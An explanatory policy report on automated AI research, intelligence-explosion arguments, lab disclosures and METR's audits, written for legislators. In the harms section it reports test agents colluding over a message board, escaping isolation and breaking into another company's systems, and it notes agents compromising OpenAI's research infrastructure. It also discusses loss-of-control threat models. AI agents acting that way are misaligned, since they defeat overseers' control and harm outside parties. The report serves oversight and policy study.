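# How expert concern about automated AI research reaches legislators, and what stands in the way of overseeing AI labs

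## What automated AI research is, and why experts want legislators to watch it

Automated AI research, or automated AI R&D, is the use of AI systems to do part or all of the work of developing AI. Most of it takes place inside a few firms, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which are called frontier AI companies, or labs, because they train the most capable general models. In 2023 the best AI systems could finish only research tasks that take a human expert seconds. By the autumn of 2026 they were finishing tasks that take hours to days, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The group includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They argue that automation could accelerate AI progress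 very sharply, that the risks would be extreme if it did, and that governments know too little about what happens inside the labs.

### The stages of AI research

Research on AI models is largely experimental. A researcher starts with an idea, such as a new way to filter the text a model learns from. They then design an experiment that trains one small model with the filter and one without, choose a measure to compare them, and keep the runs small enough for the budget. To run the experiment, they write the code, get it to work on many chips at once, and watch for crashes. They then analyze the results to decide whether the gain is real, whether it would hold in a much larger model, and what to try next.

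Automation has gone furthest in running experiments, which is mostly software engineering. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, the policy writer Dean Ball quoted OpenAI's early 2026 announcement that its staff had used early versions of a model called GPT-5.3-Codex to monitor and debug that same model's training. Choosing ideas is harder to automate because it takes what researchers call taste, a sense of which experiments are worth the computing power. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, found signs that AI is improving fast in taste too, but judged the evidence less clear than for engineering. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) expect AI to help most where checking an answer takes few resources, as in making a finished model run faster. They expect it to help less where checking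 takes more, as in designing a new model architecture.

Design and analysis fall somewhere in between. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems can sometimes predict better than experts which research ideas will work. Yet GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced OpenAI researchers complete in hours or days. One experimental system has already done every step, from generating ideas and running the experiments to writing a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference, though workshops can have lower standards than the main conference. Research is "fully automated" when AI systems run the whole process. A lab could become able to fully automate its research and still keep people involved, by choice or because a regulator requires it.

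### Some terms

Labs often use a new model for their own research before they release it, and they may never release some models. Because of this practice, called internal deployment, what legislators and other outsiders know can be months behind the systems that matter most for automated AI research.

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. Writers disagree about how broadly the term applies. Cunningham and colleagues found that some use it for any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would include almost every tool people have made, while others reserve it for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord counts everything from slight AI help to research with no humans at all, even where the gains soon fizzle out (Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence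 Explosions*). A legislator therefore learns little from hearing that a lab has "reached" recursive self-improvement without knowing which definition is meant.

"Oversight" also has two senses. Legislative oversight is when a legislature gathers information about companies and agencies. Human oversight of AI research is the extent to which a company's own staff understand and control the research that AI does. Either can fail without the other. For example, Congress might receive regular reports from a lab whose staff no longer understand what their AI systems are doing.

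### The argument for an intelligence explosion

Chan and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" to mean a large, AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. They focus on software, meaning better algorithms, code and training data. A lab can use a software improvement in its own research almost immediately, but it usually has to wait years for factories to produce better chips.

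Chan and colleagues begin their argument with the size of the workforce that AI could provide. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, tokens being the word fragments that models read and write. In one set of research tests, models produced about 500,000 tokens on jobs that ran for up to eight hours. At that rate, 10 trillion tokens would amount to some 20 million researcher-days of work every day. Chan and colleagues allow for roughly a tenfold error in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. Frontier companies now employ thousands of researchers. The estimate rests on a guess that an AI system with the skill of a top researcher would cost about as much to run as today's systems do.

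This larger workforce then improves the software. If models need less computing power to run, the same chips can support more AI researchers. If models become more capable, each researcher does better work. Either way, the workforce can do more in the next round of improvements. If AI research were fully automated, even the current pace of efficiency gains would multiply the AI workforce a hundredfold over months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

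Many technologies help improve themselves, as when better chips run better chip-design software. Chan and colleagues think AI may differ because, as it takes over more research tasks, each software advance speeds up a larger part of the research. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines. Cunningham and colleagues disagree that this is certain, because even fully automated research could slow down if the difficulty of finding good ideas rises fast enough or some other input runs short.

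### Returns to research effort

Whether the loop speeds up or fades depends on a number called the returns to research effort, or r. In the supplement to their paper, Chan and colleagues write A for the quality of AI software and E for the amount of research labour, and model progress as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left side is the speed at which software improves. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much adding labour helps; at λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software gets better. Once AI does all the research, labour E rises in proportion to software quality A, which makes the growth rate of A proportional to A^(λ−β). Each doubling of software quality then takes less time than the one before if λ exceeds β, and more time if β exceeds λ. Since r is λ divided by β, the threshold is r =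 1.

The main estimates of r come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Their central estimates for three fields of AI research (computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models) lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues average the underlying exponents to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.4. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of the present pace, the second takes 3.4 months and the third 2.6. Nine doublings take about 17 months, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. Chan and colleagues therefore project a tenfold speed-up within about a year and a half of full automation, after which a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

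If λ is cut to a third of its value, 0.47, and β stays the same, r falls to 0.46. Each doubling of software quality then takes about 46% longer than the last, so the first three take 4.5, 6.6 and 9.6 months. After those 21 months, progress is running at about a third of its starting pace. Both calculations start from today's speed and leave out any jump that would come when millions of AI researchers start work. An r below 1 therefore rules out self-sustaining acceleration, but not a temporary burst of fast progress.

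### Four frictions

In fields from agriculture to drug development, research has had diminishing returns, so keeping up the same rate of progress has taken more and more researchers. The case that AI research can overcome this rests on the estimates of r, which are weak. The 90% range for one of the three fields runs from 0.38 to 2.7, and only the range for language models is entirely above 1. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting published papers, which misses ideas that one field borrows from another. When they used OpenAI's growth in staff and computing power instead, they got an r just under 1. They also doubt that the equation still holds when the number of researchers grows by orders of magnitude in a few years, since economists designed it for economies that grow by a few percent a year. Other errors could make the case look weaker than it is. Most estimates leave out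 progress made after a model's initial training, and a brilliant AI researcher may be worth more than any number of mediocre ones.

**Compute and data.** Researchers need chips to test new ideas. Ho and Whitfill tried a simple correction for a world in which AI labour multiplies while computing power stays fixed. They divided their estimates by three, which put all of them below 1. The second worked example above applies the same cut. Chan and colleagues leave compute out of their equation "for simplicity" and discuss it separately, so their tenfold speed-up holds only if compute is not a serious limit.

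Nobody knows whether a shortage of computing power would prevent an intelligence explosion. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied how four labs divided their spending between researchers and chips from 2014 to 2024, as chips became much cheaper relative to wages. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 if labour can stand in for computing power and below 1 if it cannot. Using raw computing power, they got 2.58, which leaves an intelligence explosion possible. When they instead assumed that useful experiments must grow along with the largest models, the same data gave an estimate indistinguishable from zero, meaning that extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments. Both estimates rely on just 27 observations and on the assumption that every lab always spent a third as much computing power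 on research as on training. However, a later estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues puts experiments at 90% of OpenAI's R&D computing in 2024.

Even if there is a real limit on how fast AI research can go, it might take effect only after a large speed-up. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, one version of the bottleneck objection treats labour and compute as moderately poor substitutes and puts the ceiling at about 32 times the starting pace. At that speed, a year's progress would take eleven or twelve days, which is an explosion by any ordinary standard.

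Data is a similar problem, because the supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly to sustain even the present rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and coding, labs have got around this by letting models attempt problems and learn from automatic checks of their answers. This method suits AI research well, because an AI agent can change some code and see whether training improves. It is less suited to biology, where feedback comes from slow and costly laboratory work.

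**Hard-to-automate tasks.** If AI did nine tenths of the research instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only ten times faster. How long such a limit lasts depends on what kind of progress AI makes. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes gains in efficiency, which add AI labour only on tasks that AI can already do, from gains in capability, which shrink the share of tasks that needs people. Chan and colleagues point to theoretical work showing that fast enough automation, in hardware as well as software, could overcome these limits, but they concede that no one has data on which tasks will remain hard to automate.

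Cunningham and colleagues think a "growth spurt" is likely, in which AI quickly improves the parts of model training that are easy to optimise and then stalls on the rest. For example, code that uses half of a chip's potential can become at most twice as fast. They also consider it plausible that AI will improve quickly at AI research and other work with checkable answers without getting much better at the messier tasks that make up most of the economy.

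A large training run can take three months or more, and Ord uses an old thought experiment to show why such slow steps matter. If AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years, and then, running twice as fast, do it again in one year, then in six months, and so on, their speed becomes infinite after four years. This result depends entirely on the time per round shrinking toward zero. If each round has a minimum length, however short, infinite speed is impossible no matter how much each round achieves. Ord doubts that the time per round can approach zero, and expects growth to accelerate at first, then settle at a fast but steady percentage rate, and finally level off.

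This still leaves room for very rapid progress. The definition that Chan and colleagues use requires years of progress in months, not infinite progress, and Ord thinks a strong loop would by default produce growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite. Labs may also be able to shorten the rounds, for instance by repeatedly improving one model after its initial training, but how far that can go is unknown.

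### Forecasts and doubts

According to IFP, leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have given 2028 as their estimate for full automation of AI research. Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor will exist by the end of that year. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, used a simple model to estimate that AI will perform over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. None of these dates is a forecast of explosive AI progress. In August 2025, METR asked how likely it was that effective compute (chips and better algorithms taken together) would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median answer was 20% among experts and 8% among practised forecasters.

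Cunningham and colleagues estimated how close the loop is to sustaining itself. They measured AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many tests, and calculated that each extra point would have to raise research productivity by about 15% for the loop to sustain itself. Their rough estimate of the actual figure was 9%, even when they took Anthropic engineers' estimate of a fourfold speed-up at face value. They think the figure is rising. Later in 2026, METR examined Anthropic from the inside, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. It concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. Anthropic redacted the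 analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check the part of the finding most relevant to the four frictions.

Other signs of acceleration can be interpreted in more than one way. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, but attributed it to reasoning models, a new kind of system that works through a problem before answering. This does not prove that AI has begun to speed up its own development. In November OpenAI published figures on how well 13 of its models predict unseen text after their first phase of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that their prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve comes partly from the way OpenAI measured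 it. Mowshowitz mentions this concern in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* but doubts it.

Some observers expect no intelligence explosion. The futurist Ramez Naam made the sceptical case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) and added numbers in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). Forecasters often extrapolate the length of task, in human working time, that AI can complete on benchmarks. Naam compared such extrapolations with OpenAI's and Google's records of real internal work, at a success rate of 80%, and found the extrapolated task lengths 33 and 41 times too long. This is a serious objection to the early dates but a weaker one to the loop itself, which could start later.

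In an older piece, Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, Nathan Lambert argued that AI would improve steadily across many tasks without superhuman systems transforming any field. His argument now looks weaker for programming, since AI writes most of the code at the companies that build it. Ball describes a range of outcomes, from a one-time increase in the pace of progress, with noticeably better models every month or two, to an explosion. He considers even the lower end a serious matter for public policy.

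### Harms and benefits

A recurring fear in the paper by Chan and colleagues is that an explosion would bring forward dangers such as AI-assisted biological and cyber attacks, leaving society too little time to prepare. Defence might keep pace in computer security, where attackers and defenders both work at machine speed. In biology, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to patients one at a time.

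They also fear a loss of control. As people do less of the research, they have fewer chances to notice that something has gone wrong, and they may eventually lose the skill to do so. A system with bad aims could pass them on to the successors it helps build. The paper puts human extinction at the extreme end of this risk. In the summer of 2026, roughly 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing, supposedly in isolation from one another, coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

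Their remaining concern is that automated AI research could upset the balance of power. States, companies and branches of government can check one another only while none of them can vastly out-think the rest. A government could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and rivals who expected this might strike first. A lab with a secret and far superior system could use it to sway the people meant to regulate the lab.

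An explosion could also bring large benefits years or decades sooner, including medical cures and new ways to manufacture at the atomic scale. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the harms are uncertain. AI might become superhuman in mathematics and hacking long before it does so in general, experiments and supply chains would still take time, and AI could speed up safety research too. They still want reporting requirements and other preparations in place beforehand, mainly because an explosion would move faster than lawmaking normally does and much of the evidence that one had begun would be inside the labs.

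### How Congress informs itself and acts

In the United States, much of that task would fall to Congress, which has 100 senators and 435 voting representatives. Few have a technical background, and they rely on staff. Aides in members' own offices each cover many subjects, while committee aides usually know one field better. Several permanent committees handle AI, including those for commerce, science and the judiciary. A member who wants information from a company can send a letter with questions and a deadline. The letter has no legal force, though companies often answer, and staff can also ask for a private briefing. A committee can hold a public hearing, where witnesses, most of them invited, answer questions. If a company refuses to cooperate, the committee can issue a subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents. The majority party controls that power, so members of the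 minority can seldom use it on their own. These oversight tools produce information but do not change what a company may lawfully do. New legal duties require a bill. A member introduces it and a committee normally considers it, though most bills never get out of committee. Both chambers must then pass the same text, and the president signs it or Congress overrides a veto by a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

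## What AI companies disclose about automating their own research

Most of what Congress can learn without using these powers comes from the labs. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on how much of their research work AI now does and how fast their models are improving. Each company decided what to count, did the counting and chose when to publish.

### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic's AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged, or accepted into its main software, in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). The share was in the low single digits in early 2025, before Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure counts only merged lines that the company's tracking system can trace to Claude. It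 may be slightly low, since the system has gaps and some of the remaining lines came from automatic tools rather than people.

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because counting lines of code measures quantity, not quality.

In March 2026 Anthropic also polled 130 people on its research teams. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with a model called Mythos Preview as they would have without AI, though Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. METR (2026) had little confidence in an earlier staff survey that Anthropic used in its February risk report, because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them. By the autumn, staff who used the best internal model estimated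 that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Yet scores on Anthropic's own capability index had been rising only 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. A gap that wide is a reason not to treat individual productivity as a measure of the company's progress.

Anthropic also tried to measure its models' judgement. It collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better. Mythos Preview beat the human choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. But on 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was already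 strong, the models won only about 20% of the time.

### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI measures its agents mainly by how long they run. By mid-August 2026 they were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in its research organisation, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Before June they had run for less time than the humans worked. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end still adds a full workday to the total, so the ratio doesn't measure how much of the useful work AI did. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day, at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000. OpenAI's count of researchers includes people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

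In the post, which Fortune (2026) called "unusually granular", OpenAI sorted the agents' output by phase of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. Code dominated in January. By August agents were also doing much more technical troubleshooting and monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of their output. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. An AI classifier decided which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with an uncertain outcome, which may well be the messier ones.

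OpenAI concluded that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks lasting a few days under human direction. It is aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028. It also reported a record number of experiments per researcher, but noted that its computing power had grown too, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from AI agents.

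Nobody can rank the two companies from these numbers, because Anthropic's headline figure measures lines of code and OpenAI's measures hours of running time. A lab could be ahead on one measure and behind on the other.

### Why 80% of the code is not 80% of the research

Suppose a research project takes one person 100 hours, with 40 spent writing code and 60 on everything else, such as choosing the idea, waiting for training runs and studying the results. If AI instantly writes 80% of the code, the person's coding time falls from 40 hours to 8, but they need perhaps 10 hours to check what the AI wrote. The project now takes 60 + 8 + 10 = 78 hours, so research moves 1.28 times as fast. Even if AI wrote all the code instantly and nobody had to check it, the other 60 hours would remain, so research would move at most 1.67 times as fast.

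Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic reports that it has already run into this limit, and that human review of code has become a bottleneck.

The hours in the example are invented, and they don't explain the eightfold rise in merged code. A researcher who used the saved time to start the next project would merge only 1.28 times as much code as before. Thomas Kwa of METR has examined what the eightfold rise implies. If every project needed code and other work in fixed proportions, and each originally took half the time, faster coding could at most double the amount of code. The actual increase was much larger, so researchers are presumably using extra code in place of other work, for instance by testing many ideas rather than thinking hard about which one to test. According to METR's *Notes*, Kwa concludes that coding agents alone make individual Anthropic researchers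 more than twice as productive, though some of his colleagues disagree.

Another possibility is that much of the new code has little value. A writer at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that engineers could have AI write 90% of their code and still be less than twice as productive, because AI makes low-value code so easy to produce. METR (2026) also considers it hard to infer research productivity from lines of code. Outsiders would find it difficult to settle the matter without a record of which code people went on to use.

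It is no easier to estimate how much faster staff would speed up the company as a whole. Anthropic estimated that its overall progress would double only if the boost to its staff were roughly ten times what it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets this as a boost of about 40 times and strongly disagrees, guessing that researchers working about five times as fast would be enough. If that guess is right, a true fourfold gain would bring the company close to doubling its pace, whereas by Anthropic's estimate it would still fall far short.

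### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Pretraining loss avoids some of these problems because it measures the models rather than the staff. In pretraining, the first phase of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Researchers then test the model on text it was not trained on and record the probability p it assigned to each actual next token. The loss is the average of −ln(p). A lower loss means better predictions, and a perfect predictor would score 0.

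OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, written by Jakub Pachocki and published in November 2026, gives the loss of the company's models on its own internal code (perplexity is the same measure on another scale). GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and GPT-6.2 Astra, the latest public model, about 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability the models gave the correct token rose from 37% to 40% to 47%. Pachocki reports that OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics once the loss reached about 0.76, even though these changes look small.

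Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found that loss has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 by plotting each model's loss against its release date and fitting two straight lines that meet in February 2026. They left OpenAI's unreleased model out of the fit. The first line falls by 0.022 a year and the second by 0.156, which is 7.1 times as steep. A drop of 0.1 would take four and a half years at the old rate and less than eight months at the new one. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026), in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, gives METR's range as roughly 4 to 10 times.

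The ratio measures progress only if a drop of 0.01 means the same thing anywhere on the scale, which Pachocki doubts. Some of any text is unpredictable, so the loss has a floor above zero, and as models approach it, a smaller drop may reflect a larger gain in ability. OpenAI must also have measured all the models in the same way. The company changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for this. Release dates may also misrepresent the pace of progress, since a company can hold back a finished model for months.

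The choice of baseline matters more than any of these. OpenAI's loss barely moved for over two years. GPT-4 scored about 0.91 in 2023, and o3, a far more capable model from 2025, scored 0.902. The company was making its progress in later phases of training, so "seven times faster" compares 2026 with a period when the loss had almost stopped improving. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. OpenAI similarly credits the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only in smaller part to automation, though it says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models.

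Loss can also fail to reflect progress. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it does not capture gains from reinforcement learning, the later phase in which models learn to solve problems and write code. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. Kaplan also warns against basing development limits on loss. Customers do not pay for a low loss, so a company could make its figure look worse at almost no cost.

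### Models the public has not seen

Anthropic and OpenAI both have internal models that are stronger than any they have released, and both have published figures on them. According to 机器之心, charts in Kaplan's article of December 4, 2026 show that Anthropic's best internal model scored 186.3 on the company's capability index, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its strongest public model. Anthropic's public models gained 9.5 points between June and November, so the 6.9-point lead equals three to four months of progress at that pace. OpenAI's unreleased model has a loss of 0.732, against 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. That difference is about two months of progress at the 2026 rate, or sixteen months at the earlier rate. Neither measure shows how hard a model is to control.

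The gap also affects what outsiders can conclude about the trend. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see steady progress apart from a single jump in the spring of 2026. That interpretation no longer fits when the internal models are included.

### What the companies hold back

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, which gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. The public sentence was defensible, but it did not tell readers how close to two the company thought the figure was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from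 automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's findings before publication, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The risk of speeding up other developers is serious, but it would justify withholding the evidence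 from the public, not from a legislature that could read it in confidence.

Companies also differ in how much they publish. Naam used hardly any Anthropic data in his comparison of forecasts with real work because Anthropic had not released figures as detailed as those from OpenAI and Google.

### Marketing, lobbying or candour

Critics suspect that these disclosures are advertising. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's warning over AI self-improvement has a hidden message* asked whether the June report was more "marketing hype and bluster". A company that warns about its product's power is also telling investors that the product is powerful. Anthropic listed its shares on November 19, and eleven days later its chief executive announced that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. The shares rose about 7% that morning, though Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*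 concedes that index funds also had to buy the stock that day.

Disclosures can also support lobbying. In December, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 had each taken less than 10^26 operations to train, the threshold in several American AI laws. It had been asking lawmakers since June to lower that threshold to 10^25. The disclosure helps its case, although a lower threshold would also bring more of its own models under the rules.

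Some of the disclosures are hard to explain as marketing. OpenAI disclosed in September that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure in July, and that it had paused some training as a result. It later published data that make such restrictions look less effective. When it tightened security around its Astra models in August, the computing power they used fell by 59% in a week, but other models took up about 85% of what was freed. A company seeking publicity would also have had little reason to credit its falling loss mainly to computing power and years of human research rather than to AI. In August, Anthropic's public wording made its acceleration sound smaller than its private estimate did.

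Unfavourable details make a disclosure more believable, but a company can report every number accurately and still omit the most important one. Legal penalties for false statements do more to make a disclosure believable. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for its delayed training run, so outsiders cannot confirm the delay. Tech Trenches still believes that something was postponed, because Anthropic had already mentioned a delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

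## What outside researchers have been able to test

Outside researchers can supplement the labs' own figures by giving a released model an AI research task and checking what it produces. A few have also persuaded labs to let them examine internal models and data.

### Giving AI agents research to do

AI agents already beat human experts at some research tasks that have a fixed scoring rule, such as making a small language model train faster. A program can grade these tasks, so the tests are easy to repeat. But the scores cannot show whether an agent can choose a promising hypothesis or recognise that an approach has failed.

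Epoch AI also tested two newer models, which did better but did not fully solve the task. These models had already learned about the human method in training, so it is hard to tell how much they would have found without it. Any test of this kind becomes less informative once researchers publish a method, because later models can learn about it in training.

Kirgis and colleagues instead used unpublished research, so that the agents could not look up the answers. They took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS. One asked how language models' "personas" are structured and how far people can control them. The other asked how a model that works on tables of data could detect a change in the kind of data it was given. For each question, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra credits for chips and full web access. One of each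 original paper's authors then graded the agent's work like a conference submission, from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). The work on personas got a 2, and the work on tables of data got a 1.

The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in mainly to fix a software bug, extend the deadline and ask for clearer prose. Nine of the eleven team collaborators who made a prediction beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve.

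The agents did much worse at deciding what to do next. They started with hypotheses similar to the human authors' but dropped them after quick tests on small or artificial datasets. In the personas run, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. The agents could consult a separate AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, often for the same reasons the human graders later gave. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking the design, and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

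Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders had also spent months answering the same question in their own way. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, two of the team, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, acknowledge that their well-known position in the debate over recursive self-improvement could have influenced the work. Such bias could easily get a borderline paper rejected, but it is a weaker explanation for scores of 1 and 2, especially since both papers also exceeded the conference's page limit, which would have disqualified them before review.

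Kirgis and colleagues concede that they do not know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research and how much consists of raising a measurable score. If raising measurable scores accounts for much of the progress, agents that failed on both of these papers could still speed up a lab considerably. Kapoor and Narayanan expect automating this kind of work to bring faster progress on narrow goals such as efficiency, but not an intelligence explosion.

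The weakness may also be temporary. If AI can recognise poor research better than it can produce good research, labs could use AI reviewers to train better AI researchers. The experiment cannot settle whether AI has this advantage in reviewing, because it included no good agent-written papers for the reviewer to accept.

The study does not cover the current best models. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, and they planned to test Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5 next. Their results leave out those two models, as well as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October.

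### Measuring speed and task length

Agents can speed up research without working alone, so METR (2026) also tested whether AI makes people faster. In a trial with experienced open-source developers in early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. In a later trial, tasks took an estimated 18% less time among returning developers and 4% less among new recruits, but the uncertainty ranges for both estimates include zero. METR believes that AI was probably speeding developers up by late 2025, and that the gain could be much larger among the developers and tasks missing from the trial. People who rely heavily on AI have good reason to avoid an experiment that makes them work without it, so such trials are likely to miss more of them as AI improves. Neither trial involved researchers inside the labs.

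Tests of AI working alone have a different problem: the tasks are no longer long enough. METR estimates the length of tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they would take a human. R&D World reported that one version of the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400 hours, or from less than two working days to more than five working years. METR did not consider the figure robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, but this was a judgement that a legislator could not have reached from the score alone.

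### METR inside the labs

Outside researchers can test a company's unreleased models only if the company invites them. METR (2025) announced a plan to regularly assess whether the frontier AI industry as a whole poses a significant near-term risk of losing control of its systems. It would examine each company, not just individual models, and combine the results in a public report.

METR published its first Frontier Risk Report in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models, read their chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers) and review non-public evidence about the control of AI agents, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. METR asked whether agents might intentionally cause harm inside an AI company. It divided the question into means (what harm the agents could do), motive (why they might try) and opportunity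 (whether they would get the chance).

Each company received a private report. The company could then decide which of its non-public evidence METR could publish, but it had no editorial control over the rest. So although a company could not rewrite an unwelcome finding, it could withhold the facts readers would need to judge how serious the finding was.

To review Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR read five passages missing from the public version and a draft of an internal review, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected Anthropic to revise the public text.

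For the assessment it published in November, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the staff held about fifteen interviews and studied data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free tokens for the work. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR is funded by donations.

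With this access, METR could check how much the headline result depended on its method. The 1.9-fold rise in the growth of Anthropic's capability scores had a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods gave estimates from 1.1, barely an acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. One possible reason for the difference is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do.

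METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. For anyone worried about a feedback loop, this is the most important number in the assessment, but it is hard to check because Anthropic redacted so much of the evidence. Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR admits readers have to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. But METR kept the right to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

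### The oversight gap

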